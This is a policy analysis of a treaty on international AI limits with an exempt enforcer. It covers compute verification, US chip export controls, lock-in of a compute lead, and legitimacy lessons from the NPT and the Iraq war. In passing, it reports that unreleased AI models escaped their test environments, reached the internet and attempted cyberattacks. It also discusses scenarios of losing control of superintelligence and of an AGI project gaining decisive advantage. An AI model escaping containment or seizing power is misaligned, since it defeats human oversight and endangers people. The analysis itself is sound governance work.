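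The NPT's members meet about every five years to review it, and in 2026 they failed for the third time in a row to agree on a final document. The United States insisted on criticising Iran's nuclear programme. Iran objected to that and to the removal of a passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). Experts quoted in the Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) also blamed the five nuclear-weapon states for the lack of meaningful new steps on disarmament.

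### Whether the unequal treaty worked

Defenders of the NPT can point out that nuclear weapons have spread much less than people feared. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Six countries (the five recognised nuclear states and Israel) had probably built them by the time the treaty took effect in 1970, or about one every four years from 1945. In the 56 years since, only four more have done so (India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea), or about one every fourteen years. South Africa later dismantled its weapons, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up those they had inherited from the Soviet Union.

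The Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason so few countries have built nuclear weapons. Many members did not want a bomb, some relied on American protection, and the United States put heavy pressure on allies such as South Korea and Taiwan. Still, inspections made cheating harder, and a country could give up the bomb more easily when its neighbours were doing the same. Of the four countries that built weapons after 1970, only North Korea had joined the treaty first, and it announced its withdrawal in 2003 before testing a bomb. An unequal rule can therefore be useful even to the countries it restricts. Brazil and Argentina, for instance, each gain if the other has no bomb, regardless of what weapons the United States keeps.

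### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

An AI treaty could probably copy the NPT's two classes of state, and governments in the lower class would presumably have the same complaints. But the advantage of building more nuclear weapons levels off. The combined American and Soviet arsenals grew from fewer than twenty bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959, and most of those bombs added little strategic value, because a state that can retaliate after a surprise attack already has a strong deterrent. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious plateau like this for AI. An exempt state could keep training better models while everyone else's stayed the same, so the inequality would grow for as long as the exemption lasted.

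Countries would also lose more by giving up frontier AI than they did by giving up nuclear weapons. Sweden could abandon its nuclear weapons research without making its factories or hospitals less productive, but a country that accepted weaker AI might fall behind in both. So the countries that accepted second-class status in 1970 might well refuse it for AI.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest where the danger comes from the technology itself. A government that builds a nuclear bomb generally keeps control of it, so people worried about proliferation could reasonably care which governments had bombs. If the danger is that nobody can control a superintelligence, it matters much less who builds it. *The Coalition* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes this point. It describes nuclear non-proliferation as mostly successful but a poor model for the treaty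 it proposes, which would stop superpowers as well as terrorists from building dangerous AI. Someone who mainly fears that terrorists will misuse AI could accept an exempt enforcer, but for someone who fears losing control of AI altogether, the exemption would defeat the purpose of the limits.

### Checking the enforcer's own laboratories

Other countries would have to find the enforcer's chips and determine what they were being used for to know whether it was keeping its own rules. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) reviews possible methods. Inspectors could start almost at once by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to detect any removals. Later, chips might report their own locations by measuring how long signals take to reach servers around the world. This would be less intrusive than inspections,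 but anyone who extracted a chip's secret cryptographic key could fake its location.

Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. A data centre could keep a register of every job, and inspectors could rerun a sample on computers that both sides trusted. The aim would be to show that the unexplained chip-hours were too few to train a forbidden model.

The more chips a country has, the more exact this accounting must be, so violations are hardest to detect in the enforcer, the state that most needs checking. An H100 chip running at half its rated speed performs about 1.6 × 10^22 operations in a year. A country with 1,000 of them could perform about 1.6 × 10^25, and a run of 10^24 FLOP would use roughly 6% of that capacity. The same run would use only 0.06% of the capacity of an enforcer with 100,000 chips, so a register that accounted for 99.9% of the enforcer's work could still miss it.

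Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128, for example, could have fast internal links but only a slow link to the outside, enough to send a model's answers but not the data that chips exchange during training. This would make it hard to combine thousands of chips for one very large training run. The limit would work less well with a ceiling as low as MIRI's, because 128 H100s running at half speed could reach 10^24 FLOP on their own in about six months. Inspectors would still have to check each group or make the groups smaller.

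Most of these technical methods need years of development. Until then, physical access can often replace them, so Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have continuous access to the chips at first. Inspectors would also need to interview the enforcer's researchers in private, and whistleblowers would need somewhere safe to go, perhaps abroad. Otherwise, an employee who revealed a secret American training run to a foreign inspector might face prison for disclosing classified information.

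Military and intelligence data centres would be the hardest to inspect. An enforcer would use them to hunt for violators, so it would have a plausible reason to keep foreigners out, but they would also be the obvious place to hide a forbidden training run. Limits on the data centres' outside connections might help, since inspectors could check the cables without reading the code. However, the enforcer would still have to let the inspectors into the building.

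Other countries would also have to trust the equipment. If the United States were the enforcer, a Chinese or Brazilian inspector would reasonably wonder whether an American-designed chip's location report was genuine. Inspectors would need to examine the design, take sample chips apart and attach monitoring devices that their own countries had helped build.

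## How enforcement can become a permanent lead

An enforcer that keeps inspectors out could spend years building the AI systems it forbids everyone else to build. Even an enforcer that obeys its own rules may keep its lead permanently, because a freeze stops the countries behind it from catching up.

### What an equal freeze preserves

Suppose the United States and China both stop training larger models tomorrow, and both keep their word. On Segal's figures, the United States would still have about five times as much compute, so it could run many more copies of its models for its companies, scientists and armed forces. Its lead on the day of the freeze would become a lock-in, an advantage that is very hard to reverse.

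A shared limit on AI models lets the country that is behind narrow the gap if the limit is above its best models, because it can keep improving them while the leader waits. MIRI's limit is below models that both powers already have, so China could not narrow the gap this way.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a pause of this kind, in which the leader stops alone and a follower is six months behind. The follower needs twelve months to catch up, because at first it gets 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas, and it has less to copy as the gap closes. With as much compute as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months. These figures come from a hypothetical scenario, but they suggest how much a compute lead protects a state that has stopped training.

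Gan assumes that both countries keep adding chips during a pause, so a secret restart would reach the old frontier sooner with each month that passes. After two years, the follower's catch-up time has fallen from twelve months to under six. The other side then has less time to respond, so it must spend more on monitoring to deter cheating. In Gan's example, the agreement stops being worth its cost after about nineteen months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to about thirty-two months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. Gan fixes the leader's own breakout time by assumption, but a leader with five times the chips could presumably restart faster than anyone. A freeze on training that still allows chip-building therefore favours the strongest state, which keeps its lead and is also best placed to break the agreement.

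### How fast an exempt enforcer pulls away

The gap grows much faster if the enforcer keeps increasing its own compute. Two equal states might each start out able to train a model with 10^24 FLOP. If one accepts a cap at that level while the other enforces the cap and quadruples its own compute every year, then after three years the enforcer can train with 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, or 64 times as much as the capped state.

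Better algorithms widen the gap further if the capped state is barred from researching them. Suppose this research triples efficiency every year, so that the same chips do three times as much useful work. The gap stays at 64 if both states are allowed to do the research, but grows by a factor of twelve each year if the capped state is not.

| Years after the cap | Gap if only compute is capped | Gap if algorithmic research is barred too |
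|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 1× |
| 1 | 4× | 12× |
| 2 | 16× | 144× |
| 3 | 64× | 1,728× |

Both growth rates are illustrative but plausible. Gan also assumes that compute quadruples each year. In 2024, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the compute used in frontier training runs had been growing four- to fivefold a year, and that the compute needed for a given performance was falling about threefold a year. Shortages of electricity, money or chips could slow either trend. If both rates were only twofold, the gaps after three years would be 8-fold and 64-fold.

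A gap in compute is also not the same as a gap in ability. In Gan's model, quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress, so 64 times the compute would make progress eight times as fast for a model of given ability. Ideas also spread across borders through papers, departing employees and open-weight models, so a research ban on one country would probably set it back by less than the full factor of 27 that separates 64 from 1,728.

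The actual gap in compute between the United States and China is far smaller, because nobody has capped China. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms under two policies. If Washington lets Chinese firms rent compute from American cloud companies, the gap peaks at 7× in 2027 and falls to between 3× and 5× by 2030. If it enforces strict controls, the gap is 12× in 2027 and between 5× and 17× in 2030, depending on how many chips China can make for itself. If a cap instead froze China's compute in 2027 at a sixth of the American total, and the United States kept quadrupling its own every year, the gap would reach 384× by 2030.

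### Decisive strategic advantage

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals if it chooses. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term in AI debates. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) uses the concept to argue that the first project to build AGI, meaning AI with roughly human-level general ability, could become a world government without anyone planning it.

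Whoever builds the first such system must decide whose instructions it follows, and the obvious choice is the project's own governing board. If the system then helps to design better ones, and those design better ones still, the project may soon have superintelligence while everyone else has nothing close. Forethought, a research organisation, suggests that the project could then automate almost the whole economy, raise an army very quickly, disarm other powers without bloodshed and sabotage any rival project. Nobody could force the project to share its power, though it might choose to.

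For this to happen, several things must be true together:

- The developers can make the AI do what they want. If they can't, nobody governs through it.
- The AI improves so fast that rivals have no time to catch up or intervene.
- The improvement goes on for long enough to produce an enormous difference in ability, and doesn't level off after a modest gain.
- The project can do most of this by itself, without chip suppliers or other outsiders who could demand a share of control.

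Forethought calls its scenario speculative and published it as work in progress. Bottlenecks might slow the process, or competitors might soon catch up. Rhodium Group says that AI systems can't yet build their successors without human help, though they may be able to soon. It leaves open whether the leading country would gain a decisive lead or the benefits would arrive gradually enough for others to follow.

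An exempt enforcer could reach the same position under much weaker assumptions. Speed matters in Forethought's argument because competitors normally catch up, but if a treaty forbids them to, the enforcer can take as long as it needs. Ten years of steady progress might achieve as much as one explosive year. Forethought also thinks other countries could preserve the balance by threatening war or withholding chip-making parts until the leader gave them access to its models. Withholding parts would put little pressure on an enforcer that already controls them. But enforcement can't guarantee continued progress or make AI obedient, so the enforcer might still end up with only a modest lead, or with a system it can't control.

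### American chip controls

No state has enforced global limits on AI, but the United States has used its choke points against Chinese AI since October 2022, when the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's National Security Advisor, called the approach a "high fence around a small yard", according to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025). He meant strict limits on a few technologies with military uses and ordinary trade in everything else. But the administration also wanted the United States to stay as far ahead of China as possible in critical technologies, as Bauerle Danzman (2026) recalls in *A Strategy of Extraction*. A rule that keeps chips out of weapons laboratories also holds back civilian developers, so officials in Beijing could not tell the two aims apart.

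The wish to stay ahead showed more plainly in the "AI diffusion rule", which the Biden administration published in January 2025, in its last days. The rule sorted countries into three groups. A few close allies could buy chips freely, while arms-embargoed countries such as China and Russia could buy none. Each country in between could import the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s from 2025 to 2027, or twice that if its government signed an agreement with Washington. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) explains that the rule's designers wanted to keep the largest clusters in the United States and a small circle of allies, and to have bargaining power over everyone else. Fear of smuggling to China justified part of this, but it hardly explains why Portugal, Poland and Switzerland were in the middle group, since Carnegie rates the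 smuggling risk there as low.

The Trump administration withdrew the diffusion rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, and began negotiating with countries one at a time. The United Arab Emirates secured 500,000 advanced chips a year. Saudi Arabia got a similar arrangement as part of a $600 billion investment package. South Korea, which could have bought freely under the old rule, now faced conditions that included investing in American data centres. The old rule had at least been public, so each country knew which terms applied to it, whereas access now depended on what a government could offer.

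Policy towards China took a similar turn. In April 2025 Washington banned sales of the H20, a weaker chip that NVIDIA had designed to satisfy the earlier controls. In August it let NVIDIA and its competitor AMD resume sales in return for 15% of the revenue, after Trump first asked for 20%. The payment doesn't make the chips less dangerous. Selling them can be defended on security grounds, because Chinese developers who rely on American hardware have less reason to build their own, but that defense doesn't depend on the Treasury taking a share.

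Two months later, China used a choke point of its own to win a concession from Washington. It had restricted exports of rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. In October it paused those restrictions when Washington suspended a security rule against selling to subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies. According to TBPN Digest's *Former NSC official Chris McGuire on the US-China tech freeze* (2025), the deal also covered Chinese purchases of soybeans.

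In December 2025 Trump approved sales to China of the H200, a chip nearly six times as powerful as the H20, in exchange for 25% of the revenue. FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025) points out that the Justice Department had just arrested two businessmen over an alleged scheme to smuggle H200s and other chips to China. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to judge such exports case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them. Bauerle Danzman, a critic of the administration, concludes that it was auctioning access and had no coherent strategy. Washington had begun to choose which rules to enforce based on R, the value an enforcer extracts from others in the earlier arithmetic.

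The policy tightened again in November 2026, during a scandal over Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. Officials suspected it of passing NVIDIA chips or their computing power to Chinese customers, and press reports suggested that the Commerce Department had let its inquiry stall. The department says it acted "strictly by the book", and most of the account comes from unnamed officials, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly accused Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick of failing to keep advanced chips from China, according to Schifrin's *Bessent accuses Lutnick of failing to prevent China from obtaining Nvidia chips* (2026). Two days later the Commerce Department's export control bureau (BIS) issued a new rule, which it said the Treasury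 and the National Security Council had written (BIS, 2026).

The US interim final rule on remote access to GPUs closes a large gap by requiring licences for chips in data centres abroad that rent significant compute to Chinese companies. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts most purchases by companies headquartered in the US, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The exemption makes sense as a safeguard because the US government can supervise American companies more easily, but it also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones in five growing markets.

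The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, and the trade truce needs extending by 10 January. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, quoted in China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026), said Chinese officials blamed the new curbs on divisions inside the administration.

This record suggests that a state that controls choke points will use them for whatever it wants most at the time. It is poor evidence of a steady American plan for dominance, because a government with such a plan would be unlikely to sell H200s to its main rival. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) takes those sales as a sign that Washington hasn't consistently been racing at all. A state enforcing a treaty on AI limits could overlook violations in return for something it wants as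 easily as it could use the limits to stay ahead.

### Whether the controls kept China behind

People who think the controls worked usually point to hardware. In December 2025 FDD, a Washington research institute that opposed the H200 sales, judged the H200 far superior to chips then made in China. NVIDIA was already selling a more powerful generation by then. Alan Estevez, who ran the export control bureau under Biden, says in Covington's *China Stands to Close Gap in Tech Race With Relaxed US Controls* (2026) that Chinese chipmakers are a couple of generations behind because they can't get the best machines. He is defending his own policy, but Chinese customers seem to agree about the chips. They have reportedly ordered more than two million H200s, according to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, and the developer DeepSeek says a shortage of compute is holding back its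 models.

Critics have better evidence from the AI models themselves. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) compared China with the G7 countries and their partners in each layer of the industry. They judged the G7 group dominant in semiconductors and cloud services but level with China in AI models. Four years of chip controls had not produced a comparable lead in models. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* adds that the controls cost chip companies and their suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars, provoked Chinese bans on critical minerals and pushed Huawei, China's leading AI chip company, to rebuild the whole supply chain at home. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* accepts that the controls gained time but argues that they also created a separate Chinese industry beyond Western influence.

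It is hard to say how much of that industry the controls created. Beijing had been building up its chip makers long before 2022, and Bauerle Danzman thinks it did so partly because it expected the United States to use its position coercively. The controls made that danger real and gave Chinese chip makers a captive market.

Both readings may be right, depending on when very powerful AI arrives. If it arrives within a few years, a shortage of chips now could matter enormously. ICLE, an American law and economics institute, thinks that if it takes ten years or more, China will probably have its own advanced chips by then, and the controls will mainly have cost American companies revenue. Rhodium Group's projections also depend on Chinese production. If it grows quickly, even strict enforcement leaves the 2030 gap at 5×.

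Export controls give a lead that a determined rival can close. Global AI limits could prevent the rival from catching up. Under a treaty like MIRI's, China would have to let its new chips be monitored, and a secret chip supply would be a violation. The enforcer could treat a rival's attempt to become self-sufficient in chips as cheating.

### Threatening China into a mutual slowdown

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, want to use the American lead to end the AI race. They wrote after several unreleased models had escaped their test environments, reached the open internet and attempted cyberattacks, and after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for slower development. They assume that China will never accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, so they propose a mutual one. To get Beijing to negotiate, they want Washington to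 be ready to threaten "throttling", which means deliberately holding back Chinese AI, most obviously with chip controls.

Goldstein and Salib would have the United States stop slowing China's AI development in exchange for a deal. Rhodium Group attributes a different argument to Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls, that the United States can slow its own AI development only if it keeps slowing China's at the same time.

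Some invented numbers show how the threat might work. Suppose China values an unrestricted race at 50, a fair mutual slowdown at 40, a race under throttling at 20 and permanent second place at 10. China would rather race unless it is threatened with throttling, in which case it would prefer a fair slowdown if it trusted the offer. If it thinks Washington will keep its word with probability p and will otherwise keep it in second place permanently, accepting is worth 40p + 10(1 − p), which exceeds the 20 from racing under throttling only if p is greater than one third.

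The threat does not raise p. A harsher threat that cut the value of racing to 5 would make accepting the better choice even if p were zero. Washington would then be demanding submission, whatever it called the offer, and China would have a strong reason to look for an option that the calculation leaves out.

Beijing would therefore want evidence of Washington's aims. One clue is whether Washington has said what would end the restrictions, which it would have to do if it wanted a deal but not if it wanted dominance. None of the main American controls since 2022 has offered China more chips in return for limits on its own AI. Washington has relaxed them in exchange for revenue and rare earths, which might teach Beijing that it can get controls eased without slowing its AI development.

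Slowing down first would be a stronger signal, because a state seeking dominance would lose more by it than one that wanted limits. On Gan's figures, a leader six months ahead could stop for several months and keep its lead, and it could stop for longer if it also slowed the flow of ideas to its rival. Analysts disagree about whether the United States needs to throttle China to take that risk. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, argues that people who expect China to win if America paces itself misjudge China's capabilities, much as Americans in the late 1950s wrongly believed the Soviets led in missiles. If Vagle is right, the United States could slow down with little or no throttling, and heavy throttling would look more like an attempt to keep China down. But a short pause by itself proves little, because a state seeking dominance might also stop for three months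 if that persuaded its rival to accept permanent limits.

A country's promise not to abuse its lead in AI is weak evidence that it won't. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how a United States with AI powerful enough to violate other countries' sovereignty could commit itself not to. It could, for instance, write respect for their sovereignty into the rules its models must follow. But training doesn't reliably make models follow such rules, and foreign governments have no dependable way to check. Commitments about how it will use AI might also help adversaries coerce the United States, so an honest government would have reason to keep its promises vague, just as a dishonest one would.

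Beijing may start with little trust. *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) describes a recent meeting there where an American visitor pointed out that Washington and Moscow took more than ten years after the Cuban missile crisis to start coordinating on nuclear weapons. A Chinese counterpart replied that things had turned out badly for the Soviets.

The terms of the deal would be harder to fake. If Washington offered a freeze that kept its sixfold advantage in compute, China would in effect be accepting second place. A common ceiling high enough for China to reach would be much more convincing, but the United States would have to stop advancing while China caught up, which US chip controls were meant to prevent.

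## How the enforcer loses legitimacy and what that costs

An enforcer that exempts itself from the limits, or uses them to stay ahead, gives other countries reason to doubt that they should obey. They may still obey out of fear or self-interest, but the enforcer then has to use threats or incentives to get cooperation that they might otherwise have given willingly.

### Three reasons to obey a rule

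In *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics* (1999), the political scientist Ian Hurd gives three reasons a state might follow a rule. It may fear punishment, think the rule serves its interests, or believe the rule ought to be obeyed. Hurd calls the third reason legitimacy. Legitimacy in this sense depends on what a particular government believes, so a legitimate rule can still be unjust.

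Hurd argues that a system based on fear requires enormous spending on surveillance and gets little obedience when nobody is watching. Each use of coercion also breeds resentment, which makes people less likely to comply voluntarily the next time. Appealing to self-interest provokes less resistance, but it works only while the benefits last. A country that accepted AI limits in return for supervised compute might leave as soon as someone offered it more. Legitimacy costs more to build than a system based on fear or self-interest, but it reduces enforcement costs in the long run.

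Suppose a country would gain 10 from a secret training run and lose 20 if the enforcer caught it. Fear of punishment alone deters it only if the chance of detection is above 50%. If its government also thinks the limits are right, breaking them might bring a further loss of 6, from scruples and trouble with its own officials, whether or not it was caught. Any chance of detection above 20% is then enough. If that belief disappears, the enforcer must raise the chance of detection from 20% to 50%, raise the punishment from 20 to 50, or pay the country 6 to comply. Hurd would object to giving the belief a numerical value, because he thinks a government that accepts a rule comes to see its own interests differently, but enforcement becomes more expensive on his view too when the belief is lost.

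The enforcer also needs active help from other countries. Finding hidden chips takes customs officers who check shipments, electricity companies that report unusual customers, and engineers who inform on their employers. Most of these people work for other countries' governments or companies, and the enforcer's threats can make them fill in the forms without making them investigate further. Hurd notes that coercion works badly for tasks that need initiative or enthusiasm.

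A loss of legitimacy can be hard to notice because states that comply out of fear submit their reports on time, just as convinced states do. The enforcer may not be able to tell them apart until it asks for help.

### Source, procedure and conduct

In 1999 NATO bombed Serbian forces over Kosovo without authorisation from the UN Security Council. Chu (2025) notes in *Social Cues* that much of the world called the intervention illegal but legitimate. Thomas (2013) separates legal, moral and social legitimacy for this reason. Social legitimacy, meaning what governments and publics believe, is the kind that makes enforcement easier or harder. It can depend on who authorised the enforcer, who decides that a violation has occurred, and whether the enforcer treats friends and rivals alike.

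To justify its authority, an AI enforcer would have to show that the countries it polices gave it the job for a stated purpose and period. A treaty can establish this for its members but does much less to establish it for countries that never signed, and the MIRI draft would allow action against those countries too. The Security Council could in principle authorise action against any country, but the United States, China and Russia could each veto a resolution aimed at themselves.

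An enforcer that gathers the evidence, judges it and carries out the punishment is hard to believe even when it is right. To be believed, it would have to say in advance what counts as proof, let the accused reply, and hand the evidence to judges it did not appoint. MIRI's draft lets the accused respond but leaves the verdict to the two leading AI powers until other countries join its Council.

To pass the test of conduct, the enforcer would have to treat an ally's secret training run as it would a rival's. The nuclear exporters did not apply their rules equally when they made an exception for India. The enforcer could publish every suspected violation, including those by its own companies, and what it did about each. Washington's first big intervention against a frontier model did not obviously meet the standard of equal treatment even at home. When the Commerce Department forced Anthropic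 to suspend its best models in June 2026, the company noted that rival systems had the same vulnerability, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*.

### The Iraq war of 2003

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. By late 2002, American intelligence agencies believed that Iraq had cheated and probably held up to 500 metric tons of chemical weapons. In November the Council voted 15–0 to give Iraq a final opportunity to disarm, and UN inspectors returned.

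On 5 February 2003 the American Secretary of State, Colin Powell, presented the Council with his government's evidence that Iraq was hiding banned weapons. He played intercepted conversations and showed satellite photographs, along with drawings of mobile biological laboratories. The story of the laboratories came mainly from an Iraqi defector in Germany, who later admitted that he had lied. A month after Powell's presentation, the head of the IAEA told the Council that documents about Iraqi purchases of uranium from Niger were fakes. By then the inspectors had found missiles that exceeded the permitted range, but no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons.

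The United States, Britain and Spain then sought a second resolution to clear the way for war. They could not find the nine votes they needed, and France promised a veto, so they withdrew the draft on 17 March. American and British forces invaded three days later, with smaller Australian and Polish contingents. Washington and London argued that earlier resolutions already gave them the authority, but many international lawyers rejected that argument. Washington's hard push for a second resolution is evidence that approval was worth something. Mikulaschek (2017), in *Cueing Foreign Elite Consensus or Divisions*, cites the episode as a case in which a superpower's leaders felt they had to seek the UN's approval even though they distrusted it.

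The Iraq Survey Group, which the American-led coalition sent to look for the weapons, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile by itself in 1991 and found no credible sign that it had resumed production. The group also judged that Saddam Hussein had always intended to start again once sanctions ended, so the enforcer had been fairly accurate about his ambitions but wrong about the violation.

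Favourable opinion of the United States had fallen sharply before the invasion began. Pew Research Center (2003) found that the share of people with a favourable view had dropped since mid-2002 from 75% to 48% in Britain and from 70% to 34% in Italy. In Spain, whose government supported the war, it was 14%. Pew Research Center's *Views of a Changing World 2003* (2003), published that June, found that about 70% of Britons and 60% of Italians were favourable again. But RFE/RL reported that majorities in five of America's seven main NATO allies now wanted security arrangements more independent of Washington, from 57% in Germany to 76% in France. These polls can't separate anger at the missing authorisation from opposition to the war itself, and they don't measure the effect of the false claim, which nobody had yet exposed.

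An enforcer that loses legitimacy can also lose practical support. In 1991, with the Council's authorisation, the United States fought Iraq at the head of a broad coalition, and its partners paid most of the bill of roughly $60 billion. *Coercion Through IOs*, a study of that war, argues that working through a body with varied members reassured other governments about American intentions and so won more support. In 2003 Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops invade Iraq from the north, although Washington had offered billions of dollars in aid, and the United States paid for most of the war itself. Spain withdrew its soldiers in 2004 after voters elected a new government. The two wars differed in other ways too. Iraq had seized Kuwait in 1990, which would have made any coalition against it easier to assemble.

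The false accusation that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction still made enforcement harder ten years later. In August 2013, Syria's government killed more than 1,000 civilians with nerve gas and other chemical weapons, clearly breaking one of the most respected rules of war. David Cameron, the British prime minister, asked Parliament to support American strikes. He admitted in the debate that Iraq had poisoned public opinion, and he lost the vote even though the accusation against Syria was true. Iraq was not the only reason for the defeat, but an enforcer that has been wrong once, in public and with grave consequences, will find its next case harder to make even with better evidence.

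### Whether Security Council approval raises support

Chapman and Reiter (2004) studied how much the president's popularity rose during every militarised dispute between the United States and another state from 1945 to 2001. When the UN Security Council supported the use of force, the rise was larger by as much as nine percentage points, after allowing for other influences. They found no similar effect from regional organisations or other UN actions. The Council's support wasn't random, though, and it may have endorsed the wars that people would have liked anyway.

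Experiments deal with that problem by giving otherwise identical stories to different people. Mikulaschek asked a national sample of Americans about two invented crises, an invasion and a genocide. Support for sending American forces was six to ten percentage points higher when the Council approved unanimously than when it approved over dissent. People who read of unanimous approval were also less likely to blame their own government when the operation ran into trouble. In a similar experiment, Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz found that the Council's endorsement raises support. An earlier draft of Chu (2023) cites their work as evidence that approval does not persuade people the war will turn out well, and that the Council is not the only body whose approval can raise support.

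Chu's experiments cast more doubt on the Council's special place. In one experiment, 1,000 Americans read about a humanitarian crisis in which the United States wanted to intervene. NATO's approval alone raised support by 26.4 points compared with a case where both NATO and the Council objected. Adding the Council's approval to NATO's raised it by another 4.3 points, too little to distinguish from chance. In a separate survey of 103 British members of parliament, 47% said they would rather have NATO's approval without the Council's, and 21% preferred the Council's without NATO's. Chu attributes this to people taking their cue from countries they regard as their own kind.

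If the explanation is right, NATO should also carry little weight elsewhere, and it carried little in Egypt. Among 1,839 Egyptians, neither NATO nor the Council had a clear effect on approval of an American intervention, while the Arab League raised it by almost six points. An AI enforcer backed by Western democracies might therefore win over voters in the United States and in Japan, where Chu's results also held, but persuade hardly anyone in Egypt.

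Most of this research measures whether voters in the intervening state, or in friendly ones, support a war. For AI limits, the relevant audience is the officials of a country whose data centres an enforcer wants to close, and nobody has run the equivalent experiment on them. International approval is also far from essential for support at home, since about 72% of Americans supported the Iraq war when it began.

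### Proving an AI violation in public

Cheating on nuclear limits leaves physical traces. An inspector can wipe a cloth along a pipe, and laboratories in several countries can independently measure whether the specks of uranium on it are enriched beyond the permitted level. Seismographs around the world record a nuclear test. Governments still argue about what such evidence means, but they can usually check it without trusting the accuser.

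The Australian Institute's article says, "You cannot inspect a model the way you inspect a reactor." A model is a file of numbers with no reliable record of how much computation was used to train it. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations (FLOP) per weight for each word fragment the model learns from. A model with 70 billion weights trained on two trillion fragments therefore needs about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, just under MIRI's ceiling. Training it on three trillion would take about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is over the ceiling, and the file would be the same size. Experts could test how well each model performed, but the accused could always say that it had found a better method or better data.

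Training logs would settle whether a laboratory had broken the limits if anyone could trust them. But a laboratory can edit its own logs, and a hostile intelligence agency can forge them, as someone forged the Niger documents. The enforcer may also have to keep its evidence secret. If the evidence came from a spy in the laboratory or a tap on its network, publishing it would end the operation and might get the spy killed. The best proof might be the forbidden model or the new training method itself, and publishing either would spread what the limits exist to stop.

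Iraq destroyed its chemical weapons without inspectors present and then could not convince other governments that they were gone. A government accused of keeping a forbidden AI model would find it even harder to prove that it had deleted the model, because a copy fits on a few drives and no search could show that none survived.

Even a good test would produce many false accusations if cheating were rare. Suppose inspectors check 500 data centres, five of which are cheating, with a method that catches 90% of cheats and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. They would flag about fourteen sites, about ten of them innocent, so an enforcer that punished sites on the first flag would mostly punish innocent ones.

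Hardware is the exception, and the Australian Institute's article gives it too little weight. Sixteen thousand unregistered chips in a warehouse are about as visible as a centrifuge hall. Inspectors can photograph them and record their serial numbers, so a rule against secret clusters is much easier to enforce credibly than a rule about what the chips compute. Violations of the bans on certain research and heavy post-training leave no such evidence, so an enforcer would most often have to ask the world to trust its word when enforcing those bans.

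### What power can do without consent

Realists, who think power explains most of international politics, would tell the enforcer to worry less because success brings acceptance. The months after the invasion of Iraq partly support this view. America's rating recovered by 22 points in Britain. In May 2003 the Security Council recognised the United States and Britain as occupying powers with no votes against, and in October it authorised the multinational force in Iraq. Hurd himself concedes that many forms of rule that people now accept, perhaps including every modern liberal democracy, began with coercion.

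An AI enforcer would gain less legitimacy from success, because its achievement would be a disaster that never happened, and sceptics could always say that none was coming. They could point much more easily to the closed data centres and the medicines or products that nobody developed. Acceptance through habit also tends to take generations, while an enforcer might need other countries' help within weeks.

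Krisch (2005), in *International Law in Times of Hegemony*, finds that in periods of Spanish, British and American dominance, the strongest state used international law where it helped, withdrew where it constrained, and tried to make the law more hierarchical. It also substituted its own domestic law, which can bind foreigners who have no say in it. Under American chip controls, for example, a Commerce Department rule can bind a company in Malaysia as firmly as many treaties do, though Malaysia had no part in writing it.

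A dominant state doesn't abandon international law altogether, because the law is useful to it. Krisch (2004), in *Imperial International Law*, explains that weaker states have more influence over rules negotiated among many countries, and so more reason to follow them without pressure. Such rules may also outlast the dominance of the state that shaped them. But law can lend legitimacy to a state's power only if the law is partly independent of that state, so a state enforcing AI limits would sometimes have to lose a case and accept the result. Krisch offers his historical cases as illustrations, not as proof of the theory.

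Verfassungsblog's *Structural Rivalry, Hegemonic Contestation, and the Dynamic Resilience of International Law* (2026) argues that the United States has gone from ignoring inconvenient rules to attacking the institutions behind them, for example by sanctioning the International Criminal Court. Its main rivals present themselves as defenders of international law, but the version they defend stresses sovereignty and consent. That position may win China friends, but it would be an awkward basis for policing countries that never agreed to AI limits.

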